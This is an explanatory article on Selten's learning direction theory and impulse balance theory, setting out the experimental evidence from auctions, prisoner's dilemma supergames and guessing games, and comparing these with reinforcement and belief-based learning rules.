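# Directional learning and aspiration-based learning in games: Selten's theory and related models

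## Repeated games, feedback and the standard learning rules

Directional learning and aspiration-based learning are two families of rules for how people, or automated agents, change their choices when they play the same game repeatedly. A directional learner looks back at recent play and moves toward choices that seem to give higher payoffs. An aspiration-based learner keeps a choice if its last payoff was good enough and abandons it otherwise. Reinhard Selten (1930–2016), a German economist and one of the founders of experimental economics, built theories on both ideas. He shared the 1994 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences with John Harsanyi and John Nash for work in game theory.

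Most of game theory describes where play should settle and leaves open how players get there. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Learning and Equilibrium*, point out that rationality alone does not guarantee an equilibrium, even when everyone knows that everyone else is rational, because players may still have different expectations about how others will play. Yet in experiments, play after many rounds is often much closer to equilibrium than play in the first round. Learning rules are hypotheses about how players change their behavior over those rounds.

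### A game and its equilibrium

In economics, a game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff to every player for every combination of choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's decision. Each cell below lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
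| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A pure strategy chooses one action with certainty, such as cooperating or defecting. A mixed strategy chooses between actions at random, with fixed probabilities. Mixing is essential in some games. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ, so a predictable player loses.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only his or her own. Matching pennies has just one, in which both players show heads half the time, and the prisoner's dilemma has just one, mutual defection. If the other player in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 3q on average, while defecting earns 4q + (1 − q), which is 3q + 1. Defecting earns exactly 1 more whatever q is, so it is a dominant strategy, and cooperating some of the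 time lowers a player's average earnings.

An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. Mutual defection, the equilibrium, is the only inefficient outcome in the table, since mutual cooperation would give both players 3 instead of 1. The outcomes with a lone defector are efficient because any other outcome would give that player less than 4.

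Experimenters use the linear public goods game to study the same conflict in larger groups. In the version that Andreoni and Croson (2008) describe in *Partners versus Strangers*, each of n players divides some tokens between a private account and a common pool, and earns the tokens kept plus α times everything in the pool. If α is below 1, a token is worth more to its owner in the private account, so contributing nothing is dominant. If nα is above 1, the group gains from every token contributed, so full contribution is efficient. With two players, one token each and α = 3/4, this is the prisoner's dilemma above with payoffs on a different scale.

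### What players see and whom they meet

After a round, a player may see only his or her own payoff. *Directional learning and the provisioning of public goods* (Nax and Perc, 2015) models an extreme case, in which players do not know how many others there are, what the others did or earned, or what the pool returns. With richer feedback, a player also sees the others' actions. Still richer feedback lets a player work out the foregone payoff, which is the extra payoff another choice would have brought last period.

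Seeing the other player's action does not always reveal foregone payoffs. In the ultimatum game, one player demands a share of a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects, with rejection leaving both with nothing. As Roth and Erev (1995) observe in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, a player whose demand is rejected cannot see which demands would have been accepted. In the prisoner's dilemma, the four possible payoffs are all different, so a player who knows the payoff table can use their own payoff to work out the other's action, and then what the alternative would have earned. A cooperator would always have earned 1 more by defecting, while a defector would always have earned less by cooperating and so has forgone nothing.

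A learning rule is uncoupled if it doesn't use the other players' payoffs, and completely uncoupled if it uses only the player's own past actions and payoffs. People can apparently learn without knowing others' payoffs, though knowing them helps. Roth and Erev describe an experiment on a two-player public goods game in which only the larger contribution counts. By the tenth round, the most common outcome was the predicted one, in which the first mover gives nothing and the second provides the good alone. This was true whether or not players knew each other's payoffs, but they reached that outcome faster when they did.

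Experimenters also decide whom a player meets. A "partners" design keeps the same group together for every round, while a "strangers" design reshuffles participants into new groups after each round. Experimenters reshuffle because people need practice before a test of equilibrium is fair, but practice with the same people changes the game, since a player may cooperate today to keep the others cooperating tomorrow. Fudenberg and Levine make the corresponding point about theory. Most simple learning rules treat the others' behaviour as given, which is sensible in a large anonymous population, where it is not worth giving up money now to influence an opponent's future play.

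Andreoni (1988), in *Why Free Ride?*, introduced the comparison between partners and strangers, using groups of five, α = 0.5 and ten rounds. Strangers contributed more, the opposite of what we would expect if reputation mattered. Rachel Croson's close replication in 1996, with groups of four, found that partners contributed more. Of the 13 comparisons that Andreoni and Croson later collected, five found higher contributions among partners, four found higher contributions among strangers, and four found no difference. A more consistent pattern is that strangers' contributions vary more, so the same learning rule may fit worse among strangers simply because their choices are noisier. Andreoni and Croson still recommend using strangers to test predictions of a single-round equilibrium.

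### Learning from payoffs received

Psychologists have known since the 1890s that people and animals tend to repeat choices that turned out well, a regularity they call the law of effect. Roth and Erev built it into a rule for games. Each player attaches to every action k a number qₖ, the propensity to take it. If the player takes action k in round t and earns x, then

qₖ(t + 1) = qₖ(t) + x,

and the propensities of all other actions stay as they were. The probability of taking action k is its share of the total:

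pₖ(t) = qₖ(t) / Σⱼ qⱼ(t).

This is cumulative reinforcement. It is completely uncoupled, since other people's behaviour enters only through the payoffs it produces.

Suppose a player in the prisoner's dilemma starts with a propensity of 5 for each action. If the player defects against a cooperator and earns 4, the probability of defecting rises from 0.5 to 9/14, or about 0.64. If both cooperate, the payoff of 3 raises the probability of cooperating to 8/13, or about 0.62, and the player ignores the 4 that defecting would have earned. Even the low payoff of 1 from mutual defection makes defection slightly more likely, because any positive payoff reinforces the action that earned it. Learning also slows with experience. If both propensities were 50, the same payoff of 4 would raise the probability only to 0.52. Psychologists find the same slowing in all kinds of practice. An older model by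 Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller, which adjusts the probabilities directly, does not necessarily produce it.

Roth and Erev tested the rule, and variants with some forgetting or experimentation, on data from games in which standard theory predicts that one side will take nearly everything. In a market game, usually with nine buyers bidding for one object, offers in four countries moved towards that prediction. By the tenth round, between almost 40 and over 70 per cent of them were at the highest feasible prices. In the ultimatum game, the most common opening demand was half the money in all four countries. Ten rounds later it was still half in the United States and Slovenia and had risen only to 60 per cent in Israel. Simulated reinforcement learners also reached equilibrium quickly in the market game and stayed far from it in the ultimatum game. When Roth and Erev started the simulations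 from each country's first-round behaviour, the results diverged across countries much as the real players' behaviour had. The rule did well for such a crude model, but it does not explain the first-round differences between countries, which were taken from the data.

### Learning by best response

In the rival family, belief-based learning, a player forecasts what the others will do and picks the action with the highest payoff against that forecast. This requires more information, because the player must know his or her own payoff table and see what the others did.

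In Cournot adjustment, which goes back to Antoine Augustin Cournot's work of 1838, each player expects the others to repeat their last actions. The player therefore switches straight to the ex-post best choice, the one that would have given the highest payoff last period given what the others did. *Belief Learning*, a Palgrave reference entry, states that this leads to equilibrium in any game that players could solve by eliminating dominated strategies one after another. The prisoner's dilemma is such a game. In matching pennies, whoever lost the last round switches, so play cycles.

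Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, replaces the last round with the whole record. For each action s the opponent might take, the player keeps a weight w(s), starting from some initial value, and adds 1 to it whenever the opponent takes s. The player's belief that the opponent will take s next is

w(s) / Σ w(s′),

where the sum runs over all the opponent's actions, and the player chooses a best response to those beliefs. The rule amounts to assuming that the opponent draws every action from one unchanging distribution. When the opponent is learning too, the assumption is false, and the results can be odd. Fudenberg and Levine give an example from work by Fudenberg and David Kreps. Two players each choose A or B and earn 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. Both begin with a weight of 1 on A and √2 on B, so both expect B and play A. Now A has the greater weight,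 so both play B, then both play A again, and so on without end. Over time each player's record approaches half A and half B, which is exactly the mixed equilibrium of the game. They earn nothing in any round. A learning process can match an equilibrium on average, then, while the players never do what the equilibrium describes.

Randomised versions of fictitious play avoid that problem and converge in several classes of two-player games. But Michel Benaïm and Morris Hirsch proved that the randomised rule does not converge in a three-player version of matching pennies.

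The two families differ even in the prisoner's dilemma. Defecting is the best response to any belief about the other player, so a best-response learner defects from the first round, whereas two reinforcement learners who happen to cooperate early become more likely to cooperate again.

*Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games* (Camerer and Ho, 1997) combines reinforcement and belief-based learning in one model. The model credits the action a player took with the payoff it brought, and every other action with a fraction δ of the payoff it would have brought. Setting δ to 0 gives reinforcement learning, while setting it to 1 gives Cournot adjustment or fictitious play, depending on how fast old experience fades. The estimates of δ from three sets of experimental data were around 0.5.

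An estimate halfway between the two suggests that people attend to the payoffs they missed, but less than to those they received. This estimate needs some caution, because Fudenberg and Levine cite work by Timothy Salmon showing that experimental data have little power to tell one learning model from another.

### Good enough, or better than the alternative

Neither family includes the idea of a payoff that is good enough. Herbert Simon brought that idea into economics. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he argued that choosing the best option in any truly complex situation takes more knowledge and calculation than people can manage. He proposed that they sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones and take the first satisfactory option they find. Someone selling a house might settle on $15,000 as an acceptable price and take the first offer above it. A chess player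 might stop searching after finding a good move. Simon tried this on two middle-game positions, where looking eight moves ahead for each side would involve about 10²⁴ variations, and found he needed to examine fewer than 100.

In a game, a player's aspiration level is the payoff that separates satisfactory from unsatisfactory outcomes. Simon took the term from psychology, and *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) traces it to German work of 1931. He suggested that the level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, so that a person who keeps failing eventually finds something acceptable. This strategy of combining search with an aspiration level came to be known as satisficing.

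A player can compare a payoff with what another choice would have yielded or with an aspiration level, and the two comparisons can lead to different behavior. Suppose a player in the prisoner's dilemma has an aspiration level of 2. After mutual cooperation, the payoff of 3 is satisfactory, so this player has no reason to change, but a player who looks at forgone payoffs sees that defecting would have yielded 4 and is inclined to defect. After mutual defection, the payoff of 1 is unsatisfactory, so the first player tries something else, while the second sees that cooperating would have yielded 0 and keeps defecting. The two comparisons favor the same choice only when one player cooperates and the other defects.

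Selten's original directional rule relies entirely on foregone payoffs and contains no aspiration level. In learning direction theory, Selten claims that when players change their choices, they move toward the ex-post best choice more often than chance would produce. Camerer, Ho and Chong, in *Behavioural Game Theory*, likewise summarise the theory as movement in the direction of the observed best response. Cournot's rule is stronger because it requires players to move all the way to that response.

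"Directional learning" also has a second meaning. Nax and Perc use the term for a rule in which the direction comes from changes in a player's own payoff. Each player contributes to a public good with some probability and adjusts that probability in small fixed steps. The probability goes up a step if the player has just started contributing and the payoff rose, or has just stopped and the payoff fell. It goes down a step if the payoff fell after the player started contributing or rose after the player stopped. If the action or the payoff has not changed, the probability drifts at random. The previous payoff works much like an aspiration level here, and players don't need to know what payoff the other choice would have given.

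The two meanings can imply opposite changes in behavior. Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma defect in one round, earning 1 each, and then both happen to cooperate in the next, earning 3 each. Under Nax and Perc's rule, each player becomes more inclined to cooperate, because their payoff rose when they switched to cooperating. Under Selten's rule, any change should be toward defection, because each player could have earned 4 by defecting.

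## Selten's learning direction theory

The theory grew out of experiments in which people played the prisoner's dilemma a fixed number of times. If two players know they will meet for exactly ten periods, neither gains by cooperating in the last one, so both should defect. Cooperating in the ninth period then can't lead to cooperation in the tenth, so both should defect in the ninth too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. In equilibrium, both players defect throughout. People do not play this way, and Selten and Stoecker (1986), in *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, tried to explain what people do instead.

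### Defecting before the other player does

Thirty-five students in Bielefeld each played 25 of these ten-period games, changing opponents after every game. Mutual cooperation paid each player 60 pfennigs a period and mutual defection paid 10. A lone defector earned 145 while the other player lost 50. The students first learned to cooperate and only later learned to defect shortly before the end of a game. In the last five games, 96 per cent of pairs cooperated for at least the first four periods and, once either player had defected, both defected until the end.

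Suppose both players plan to defect from period 9. Each earns 60 in each of the first eight periods and 10 in each of the last two, a total of 500. Either could have earned 585 by defecting in period 8, so both have a reason to plan an earlier defection next time. Now suppose a player defects in period 8 while the other is still cooperating. This player earns 585 but cannot see when the other would have defected. Defecting earlier could not have earned more, but defecting later might have. If the other planned to defect in period 10, defecting in period 9 would have earned 635.

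Selten and Stoecker turned this reasoning into a model. Each player has an intended period of first defection, k, and revises it after each game:

- If the opponent defected first, the player moves to k − 1 with probability α.
- If both defected in the same period, the player moves to k − 1 with probability β.
- If the player defected first, he or she moves to k + 1 with probability γ, unless k is already 10.

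Otherwise k stays the same. The three probabilities differ from player to player but do not change over time.

Players moved in a direction that the model excludes in only 21 of 585 cases. This slightly overstates the model's success, because the 585 include games after which a player did not change plans. When the opponent defected first, Selten and Stoecker also had to infer the player's own plan from written comments and stated expectations. In a harder test, they estimated the probabilities from the first 20 games and used them to simulate the last five. They ranked the players in each group by how far their plans shifted. The simulated and actual rankings were positively correlated in all five groups they could test, with coefficients from 0.46 to 0.96, but only three of the correlations were statistically significant.

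The average planned defection moved from period 9.2 in the thirteenth game to period 7.4 in the last. Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) note that Andreoni and John Miller found the opposite in 1993, with first defections coming later as players gained experience. Directional learning is compatible with both trends, since people who keep meeting earlier defectors should defect earlier and people who keep defecting first should defect later.

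### Ex-post rationality

The name "learning direction theory" comes from Selten and Buchta's *Experimental Sealed Bid First Price Auctions with Directly Observed Bid Functions*, which circulated in 1994 and was published in 1999. They explained the idea with an archer who shoots at a tree trunk. If the arrow misses the trunk on the left, the archer aims further to the right next time, and vice versa.

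The archer needs a rough causal picture in which turning the bow to the right sends the arrow to the right, but doesn't need to know any ballistics. An archer who could see the tree only in a mirror might correct the wrong way. The archer also needs to know which side of the tree the arrow passed, because someone who learns only that it missed can't tell which way to turn.

Selten, Abbink and Cox (2001), in *Learning Direction Theory and the Winner's Curse*, state the principle for anyone who has to choose a number p in each period t. They call it ex-post rationality:

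- pₜ ≤ pₜ₋₁ if a lower choice, but not a higher one, might have been better last period.
- pₜ ≥ pₜ₋₁ if a higher choice, but not a lower one, might have been better last period.

Learning direction theory predicts only that changes follow this principle more often than they would by chance. Other influences may push choices the other way, but the theory assumes that ex-post rationality is the strongest influence. It does not predict how likely a change is or how large it will be. Selten (1997) made clear in *Lernrichtungstheorie* that an unchanged choice is not evidence for or against the theory.

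Because only forgone payoffs matter, a bidder who just made a large profit still has reason to bid less next time if a lower bid would also have won.

### Three outcomes of an auction

In a first-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder gets the object and pays that bid. Suppose the object is worth 80 to a bidder who bids 60.

| Outcome | Highest rival bid | Better in hindsight | Predicted change |
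|---|---|---|---|
| Won | 50 | A bid between 50 and 60 | Lower |
| Lost opportunity | 70 | A bid between 70 and 80 | Higher |
| Outpriced | 90 | Nothing | None |

Winners often do not find out the next-highest bid, so they know only that a lower bid might have been enough. This is why the principle is phrased in terms of what might have been better. The theory makes no prediction for an outpriced bidder, who could have won only at a loss.

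Selten and Buchta ran 50 such auctions with each of nine groups of three bidders. In each auction, the object's value to each bidder was a new random number between 0 and 100. A bidder who bids 60 for an object worth 80 and then 30 for one worth 40 may be following the same rule both times. Selten and Buchta therefore asked bidders to specify a bid for every possible value before learning the actual one. This let the researchers check whether a bidder then changed the bid for the value that had just come up.

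If all three bidders are risk-neutral, each bids two-thirds of the value in equilibrium and has no reason to change. The participants, however, changed their bids considerably, and a substantial fraction of their bidding plans included lower bids for some more valuable objects. Selten reports statistically significant tendencies to lower bids after winning and raise them after a lost opportunity.

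### Why buyers keep overpaying

Learning direction theory can also explain why people sometimes fail to learn. In 1971, three petroleum engineers observed that companies that won auctions for oil fields lost money on average. Whoever most overestimates a field is likely to bid the most for it, a problem known as the winner's curse.

William Samuelson and Max Bazerman reduced the problem to a task for one person. A buyer bids x for a firm that is worth v to its owner and 1.5v to the buyer, where v is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The owner knows v and accepts any bid of at least v. The buyer may reason that the firm is worth 50 to the owner and 75 to the buyer on average, so a bid a little above 50 should be profitable.

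This reasoning is wrong because the owner sells only when v is no higher than x. In those cases v averages x/2, so the firm is worth an average of 3x/4 to the buyer, who pays x. The buyer loses an average of x/4 per purchase, so the best bid is 0.

We might expect people to discover this from their losses. But when Sheryl Ball, Bazerman and John Carroll had 37 people make the decision 20 times, the average bid stayed near 50. Selten and colleagues explain this by what buyers see after each bid. Once a buyer learns v, the best bid in hindsight is exactly v. A buyer who bid more than v has overpaid and has a reason to bid less. A buyer who bid less than v has missed a profit of 0.5v and has a reason to bid more. With a bid of 50, the two are equally likely. Below 50, missed profits are more common, and above 50, overpayments are more common. Buyers who learn in this way have no tendency to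 approach 0, however long they practise. (Impulse balance theory, which comes next, uses the sizes of the missed profits and overpayments to predict where bids will settle.)

Selten and colleagues gave people a better chance to find the optimum. Their 54 participants in Bonn each made 100 bids against a computerised owner and learned v after every bid, even if the owner had rejected it. The possible values ranged from 1 to 99 for 18 participants, from 11 to 99 for another 18, and from 21 to 99 for the rest. The best bids were 1 or 2, 21 or 22, and 41 or 42 respectively, so the optimum was not always at the edge of the range. Everyone started with 250 units of experimental money and received another 20 each period to keep them from going bankrupt.

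Average bids did not obviously move towards the optimum in any condition. Selten reports that when the lowest value was 1, the average bid was 38.2 in period 10 and 33.5 in period 90. The downward trend in this condition was statistically significant, but at that pace bids would have taken many hundreds of periods to reach 2.

### How much agreement would chance produce?

To test the theory, we need to know how often people would move in the predicted direction if they ignored what had happened. That rate is not one half, as one might assume.

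Put all values and bids on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose a buyer picks every bid at random. After a bid of 0.9, the value is below the bid with probability 0.9, and the theory then predicts a lower bid. The next random bid is also lower with probability 0.9. The value and the next bid are both lower with probability 0.81 and both higher with probability 0.01, so the buyer agrees with the theory 82 per cent of the time. For any bid x, the probability of agreement is

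x² + (1 − x)²,

which averages 2/3 over all bids from 0 to 1. This is the 67 per cent that Selten and colleagues give for random bidding when the lowest value is 1.

For some buyers, the right benchmark is higher than 67 per cent. A buyer who alternates between 20 and 80 without looking at the results would act as the theory predicts about 80 per cent of the time, since most values are below 80 and most are above 20.

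Selten and colleagues solved this by giving each participant a separate benchmark. They kept the person's 100 bids in their original order and randomly shuffled the 100 values, which removes any connection between a bid and the value that came before it but preserves the person's habits. They shuffled the values rather than the bids because people often repeated a bid, and shuffling the bids would have broken up those repetitions and created changes that nobody had made. They then compared r, the share of the person's actual bid changes that went in the predicted direction, with ρ, the average share after shuffling. The person's surplus is s = r − ρ. For the buyer who alternates between 20 and 80, r and ρ are both about 0.8, so the surplus is about 0.

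If people ignore past values, the average surplus should be zero. Selten and colleagues rejected that hypothesis in favour of a positive surplus at the 0.5 per cent level in all three conditions. This result is the experiment's best evidence for the theory, because a tendency to return to middling bids cannot produce it.

### Buyers who followed other principles

Some participants seemed to have worked out a bid in advance. Selten and colleagues grouped all 54 by the bid each made most often.

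| Group | Apparent aim | Matching bid if the lowest value is 21 | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisers | Highest expected profit | 40 to 42 | 10 |
| Loss avoiders | Highest bid that cannot lose money | About 30 | 3 |
| Asset conservers | Highest bid that cannot lose more than the fixed income of 20 | About 50 | 8 |
| Gamblers | Largest possible gain | 99 | 2 |
| Refusers | No purchase at all | 0 | 2 |
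| Adapters | None of these | Varies | 29 |

Seven of the 15 participants who had taken a course in game theory were optimisers, compared with three of the 36 who said they had not.

The adapters, just over half of the participants, had significantly larger surpluses than the others. They are the participants who fit no other category, but the comparison isn't circular, because participants were grouped by their most frequent bid, while the surplus depends on how bids followed values. The average surplus was also positive among optimisers, loss avoiders, asset conservers and refusers, so some of them probably learned from hindsight too.

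Both gamblers had negative surpluses. Selten and colleagues suspect that the cause was the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of low numbers makes a high one more likely. Under learning direction theory, someone who has just bid high and seen a low value would lower the next bid, but someone who believes the fallacy expects a high value to be due and may raise it. This explanation is plausible and would account for results opposite to the theory's predictions, but two people are too few to establish it.

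### Guessing a fraction of the average

In auctions and bidding tasks, the variable that players adjust is clearly the bid. It was less clear in the game that Nagel (1995) studied in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*. Groups of 15 to 18 people each chose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to a fixed fraction of the average won 20 marks. In seven of the sessions, the fraction was 1/2 or 2/3. The only equilibrium is then for everyone to choose 0, because otherwise somebody could improve their chances by choosing a lower number. Each group played four rounds and saw all the numbers after each round. In one session with the fraction 1/2, the median choice fell from 17 to 7, then 3, then 2.

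Since everyone's numbers were falling, Nagel applied the theory to each player's adjustment factor rather than to the numbers themselves. The adjustment factor is the player's number divided by the average of the previous round, or by 50 in the first round. Suppose the fraction is 2/3 and the first-round average is 36, so the target is 24. A player who chose 40 had a factor of 40/50 = 0.8, while the best factor would have been 24/50 = 0.48. The theory predicts a lower factor in the next round, which means a number below 0.8 × 36, or about 29.

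The share of non-winning players who behaved as predicted ranged from 67 to 78 per cent across sessions, with a mean of 73 per cent. Predicting that everyone would lower their factor would have been right 58 per cent of the time. Nagel also considered whether players were reasoning more deeply each round about what others would think others would think. She found no general increase in this depth of reasoning and preferred the directional explanation.

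The 73 per cent figure probably overstates how much players learned from hindsight. Nagel did not shuffle the results to find a chance benchmark, and a player whose factor was unusually high in one round would tend to have a lower one in the next even without learning. Her data also support other accounts. In *Boundedly Rational Rule Learning in a Guessing Game*, Stahl (1996) fitted them with a model in which players switch between depths of reasoning according to how well each has worked, and it fitted much better than the other learning models he tried.

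### Changing what bidders see

If people learn from what would have been better, their behavior should depend on what they can find out about it. Neugebauer and Selten's *Individual Behavior of First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2002, published 2006) tested this with 174 participants in Bari. Each bid in 100 auctions for an object that was always worth 100 to them. They knew that their rivals were two to eight computerised bidders whose bids were random numbers between 0 and 100. Since participants had no opponents to figure out and the object's value never changed, standard theory predicts that each person will find a bid and stick to it.

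Participants changed their bids 87 per cent of the time. About 62 per cent of all decisions were changes in the predicted direction, 26 per cent were changes in the opposite direction and 13 per cent left the bid as it was. Neugebauer and Selten then shuffled the rivals' highest bids 1,000 times to estimate how often each person would have moved in the predicted direction by chance. Of the 174 participants, 160 did so more often than chance, by an average of 18 percentage points. The other 14, or 8 per cent, did so slightly less often. If everyone had ignored the results, around half would still have done better than chance by luck, so the 92 per cent who did should be compared with that half.

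Each participant saw one of three kinds of feedback. Some learned only whether they had won. Others also saw the winning bid, as in most auction experiments, so losers learned exactly how much they would have had to bid, but winners learned nothing about how much they had overpaid. A third group always saw the highest rival bid. First bids did not differ significantly between the conditions. But over the whole experiment, 75 per cent of those who saw the winning bid had average bids above the risk-neutral equilibrium, compared with 41 per cent of those who learned only whether they had won and 48 per cent of those who always saw the highest rival bid.

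Neugebauer and Selten explain high bids in auction experiments by arguing that people respond more readily to clear information. Participants who saw only the winning bid raised their bids after 65 per cent of losses and lowered them after 59 per cent of wins, so their bids drifted upward. Economists had often attributed high bids to risk aversion, since a higher bid gives up some profit for a better chance of winning. But risk aversion does not explain why bids vary with the feedback participants see, because different feedback does not make people more risk-averse.

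This is strong evidence that hindsight affects bidding, because the experimenters controlled what bidders could learn in hindsight. The evidence on clarity is more tentative. Participants who saw the winning bid raised their bids after a loss significantly more often than those who saw no numbers (65 per cent of the time against 60 per cent). But winners who saw the highest rival bid were not significantly more likely to lower their bids than winners who did not (63 per cent against 59 per cent).

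### Is the theory too weak to refute?

By 2001, Selten and colleagues could list twelve successful applications of the theory, including studies of bargaining, markets and coordination. Selten and Neugebauer (2019) later found the same pattern in how people adjusted their portfolios in experimental stock markets. But we can't judge from a list of successes how often the theory fails, and a critic might say that it could hardly fail. It allows people to change their choices by any amount, to leave them unchanged and sometimes to move in the wrong direction.

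Selten admitted that the theory's predictions were weak, but he argued that a well-supported theory of this kind is probably more useful than one that predicts more but has little evidence behind it. He also argued that economists should build quantitative models on qualitative findings they can trust.

The shuffling test also answers much of the criticism, because it turns the theory into a claim that could easily be false, namely that the average surplus is above zero. The average would be about zero if people ignored the results, and negative if they believed in the gambler's fallacy. Either could have happened in three separate groups of 18 buyers and among Neugebauer and Selten's 174 bidders.

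The criticism is more convincing where a researcher has to decide which quantity people are adjusting. Suppose a player in Nagel's game chooses 20 when the average is 36 and the target is 24, and then chooses 16. The adjustment factor has risen from 20/50 = 0.40 to 16/36 = 0.44, towards the best factor of 0.48, so this player's behavior supports the theory. But the number itself has fallen, although a higher number would have been better in the previous round. If Nagel had applied the theory to the numbers, this player would have counted against it. Her use of adjustment factors was sensible in a game where everyone expects the numbers to fall, but the theory has no rule for choosing which quantity to use.

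The theory also doesn't specify how large the surplus should be. An average of 1 percentage point would support it as well as 18 would, provided the experiment was large enough to detect it. A Cournot player, who always chooses what would have been best last period, would pass the test perfectly. To distinguish these possibilities, or to predict where bids will settle, a theory has to specify how strongly people respond to a missed payoff.

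## Impulse balance: numerical predictions from directional learning

To get numerical predictions from learning direction theory, Selten measured how strongly a person is pulled in each direction. He and his colleagues call this pull an impulse. It points toward the choice that would have been best in hindsight, and its size is the foregone payoff. Losses count extra because people tend to be more sensitive to losses than to gains.

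Impulse balance theory is the conjecture that, in the long run, choices gather around the point where a person's expected upward and downward impulses are equal. This point can be calculated without modeling how bids change from one period to the next, which would require many more assumptions.

### Overpaying and missing out

Selten and colleagues first applied the idea to their bidding task, in which a buyer bids x for a firm worth v to its owner and 1.5v to the buyer. The best bid in hindsight is v, so three amounts matter:

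- **Overpayment:** a buyer who bids more than v pays x − v more than necessary.
- **Loss:** a buyer who bids more than 1.5v also loses x − 1.5v on the deal, and this amount adds to the downward impulse.
- **Missed profit:** a buyer who bids less than v misses a profit of 0.5v.

Suppose the buyer bids 50. If v is 20, the buyer overpays by 30 and loses 20, so the downward impulse is 30 + 20 = 50. If v is 40, the buyer overpays by 10 but still makes a profit, so the downward impulse is 10. If v is 80, the buyer misses a profit of 40, which is the upward impulse.

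The impulse balance point is the bid at which

expected overpayment + expected loss = expected missed profit.

Suppose v is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The buyer overpays with probability x/100, by x/2 on average, so the expected overpayment is x²/200. The buyer makes a loss when v is below 2x/3. This happens with probability x/150 and costs x/2 on average, so the expected loss is x²/300. The buyer misses a profit with probability (100 − x)/100, and the average profit missed is (100 + x)/4. The equation becomes

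x²/200 + x²/300 = (10,000 − x²)/400,

which simplifies to 13x² = 30,000, so x is about 48. There is only one solution, because the left side rises with the bid while the right side falls.

In the experiment, v was a whole number from a lowest value of 1, 11 or 21 up to 99. Selten and colleagues compared the three balance points with the average bids of the adapters, the participants who did not seem to have worked out a bid in advance.

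| Lowest value | Published balance point | Solution of the equation | Adapters' average bid | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.5 | 48.2 | 44.5 | 3.0 |
| 11 | 57.0 | 57.0 | 54.7 | 2.8 |
| 21 | 65.2 | 65.3 | 64.1 | 2.1 |

The first published figure matches the average bid exactly but seems to be a mistake, since the equation gives 48.2. Selten and colleagues report that all three predictions were within one standard error of the average bid, but with the corrected figure only two are.

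The fit is still good for a theory with no parameters estimated from the data, and it depends on the extra weight for losses. Without the loss term, the balance points would be 57.9, 64.1 and 70.2, all well above the actual bids. But three averages are not a demanding test, since predicting the middle of each range (50, 55 and 60) would have come within two standard errors every time.

### Why bids might gather at the balance point

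Selten and colleagues did not prove that bids gather near the balance point in their experiment, but they proved a related result for a simpler process in which a person can only move to the next bid up or down.

The possible bids are numbered from 1 to n. Let pᵢ be the probability of moving up from bid i to bid i + 1, and qᵢ the probability of moving back down from i + 1 to i. Suppose pᵢ falls and qᵢ rises as the bids get higher. This is reasonable in the bidding task, where higher bids lead to smaller missed profits and larger overpayments on average. Selten and colleagues call this a monotonic ladder process. Their theorem links the process's balance point to the mode of its long-run distribution, which is the bid people make most often.

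The proof is short. Let xᵢ be the long-run share of periods spent at bid i. Anyone who crosses from i to i + 1 must come back before crossing again, so in the long run people cross each gap equally often in both directions:

xᵢpᵢ = xᵢ₊₁qᵢ, and therefore xᵢ₊₁/xᵢ = pᵢ/qᵢ.

The ratio pᵢ/qᵢ falls as i rises. While it is above 1, each bid is more common than the one below it, and once it is below 1, each bid is less common than the one below it. The distribution therefore has a single peak, just above the last gap that people are more likely to cross upward than downward. If the ratio is exactly 1 at some gap, the bids on either side of it are equally common and share the peak. (The published theorem places the peak one step lower, but the equation in its own proof places it here.)

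For example, suppose values range from 0 to 100, buyers can bid only multiples of 5, and their probabilities of moving are proportional to the expected impulses. A bid of 45 is then 1.24 times as common as a bid of 40, and a bid of 50 is 0.96 times as common as a bid of 45. The most common bid is therefore 45, the highest available bid below the balance point of 48.

Real buyers can jump from 20 to 80, so the theorem makes the conjecture plausible but doesn't prove it for the experiment. Selten and colleagues compared the balance points with average bids because averages are more stable than modes. The adapters' most frequent bids averaged 44.5, 57.5 and 67.6 in the three conditions, also fairly close to the predictions.

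### What bidders learn about the losing bids

Impulse balance can also describe how feedback changes bids. *Impulse Balance Equilibrium and Feedback in First Price Auctions* (Ockenfels and Selten, 2004; journal version 2005) reports that sellers in experimental first-price auctions earned less when bidders received feedback on the losing bids, which shows winners exactly how much they could have saved.

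Ockenfels and Selten captured the data with a weighted version of impulse balance that also includes a concern for how one's own result compares with other people's. A simplified auction shows why the weights matter. Suppose there are two bidders, the object's value to each is a random number between 0 and 1, and both bid the same fraction a of their value. Averaged over all possible values, a bidder's expected overpayment is a/6 and the expected missed profit is (1 − a)²/6. If missed profits count w times as much as overpayments, the impulses balance when

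w(1 − a)² = a.

With equal weights, a is 0.38. This is below the risk-neutral equilibrium, in which bidders bid half their value, whereas people in these experiments usually bid above that equilibrium. Setting w to 2 raises a to 0.5, and setting it to 4 raises a to 0.61.

Suppose overpayments count half as much when winners can't see the losing bids. If w is 2 when they can see them, it is 4 when they can't, and bids rise from 50 to 61 per cent of value. The theory implies that bids will rise, but the size of the rise depends on a weight that researchers have to estimate. In the bidding task, researchers only had to assume that losses count twice.

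### Impulses in games with two strategies

Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2-Games*, extended impulse balance to games in which two players have two strategies each. They chose games like matching pennies, whose only Nash equilibrium is mixed. Players in these games adjust the probability of choosing one strategy over the other, rather than raising or lowering a bid.

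One of the experimental games, which Selten and Chmura call game 3, has these payoffs, with player 1's listed first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 8, 6 | 0, 14 |
| **Down** | 7, 7 | 10, 4 |

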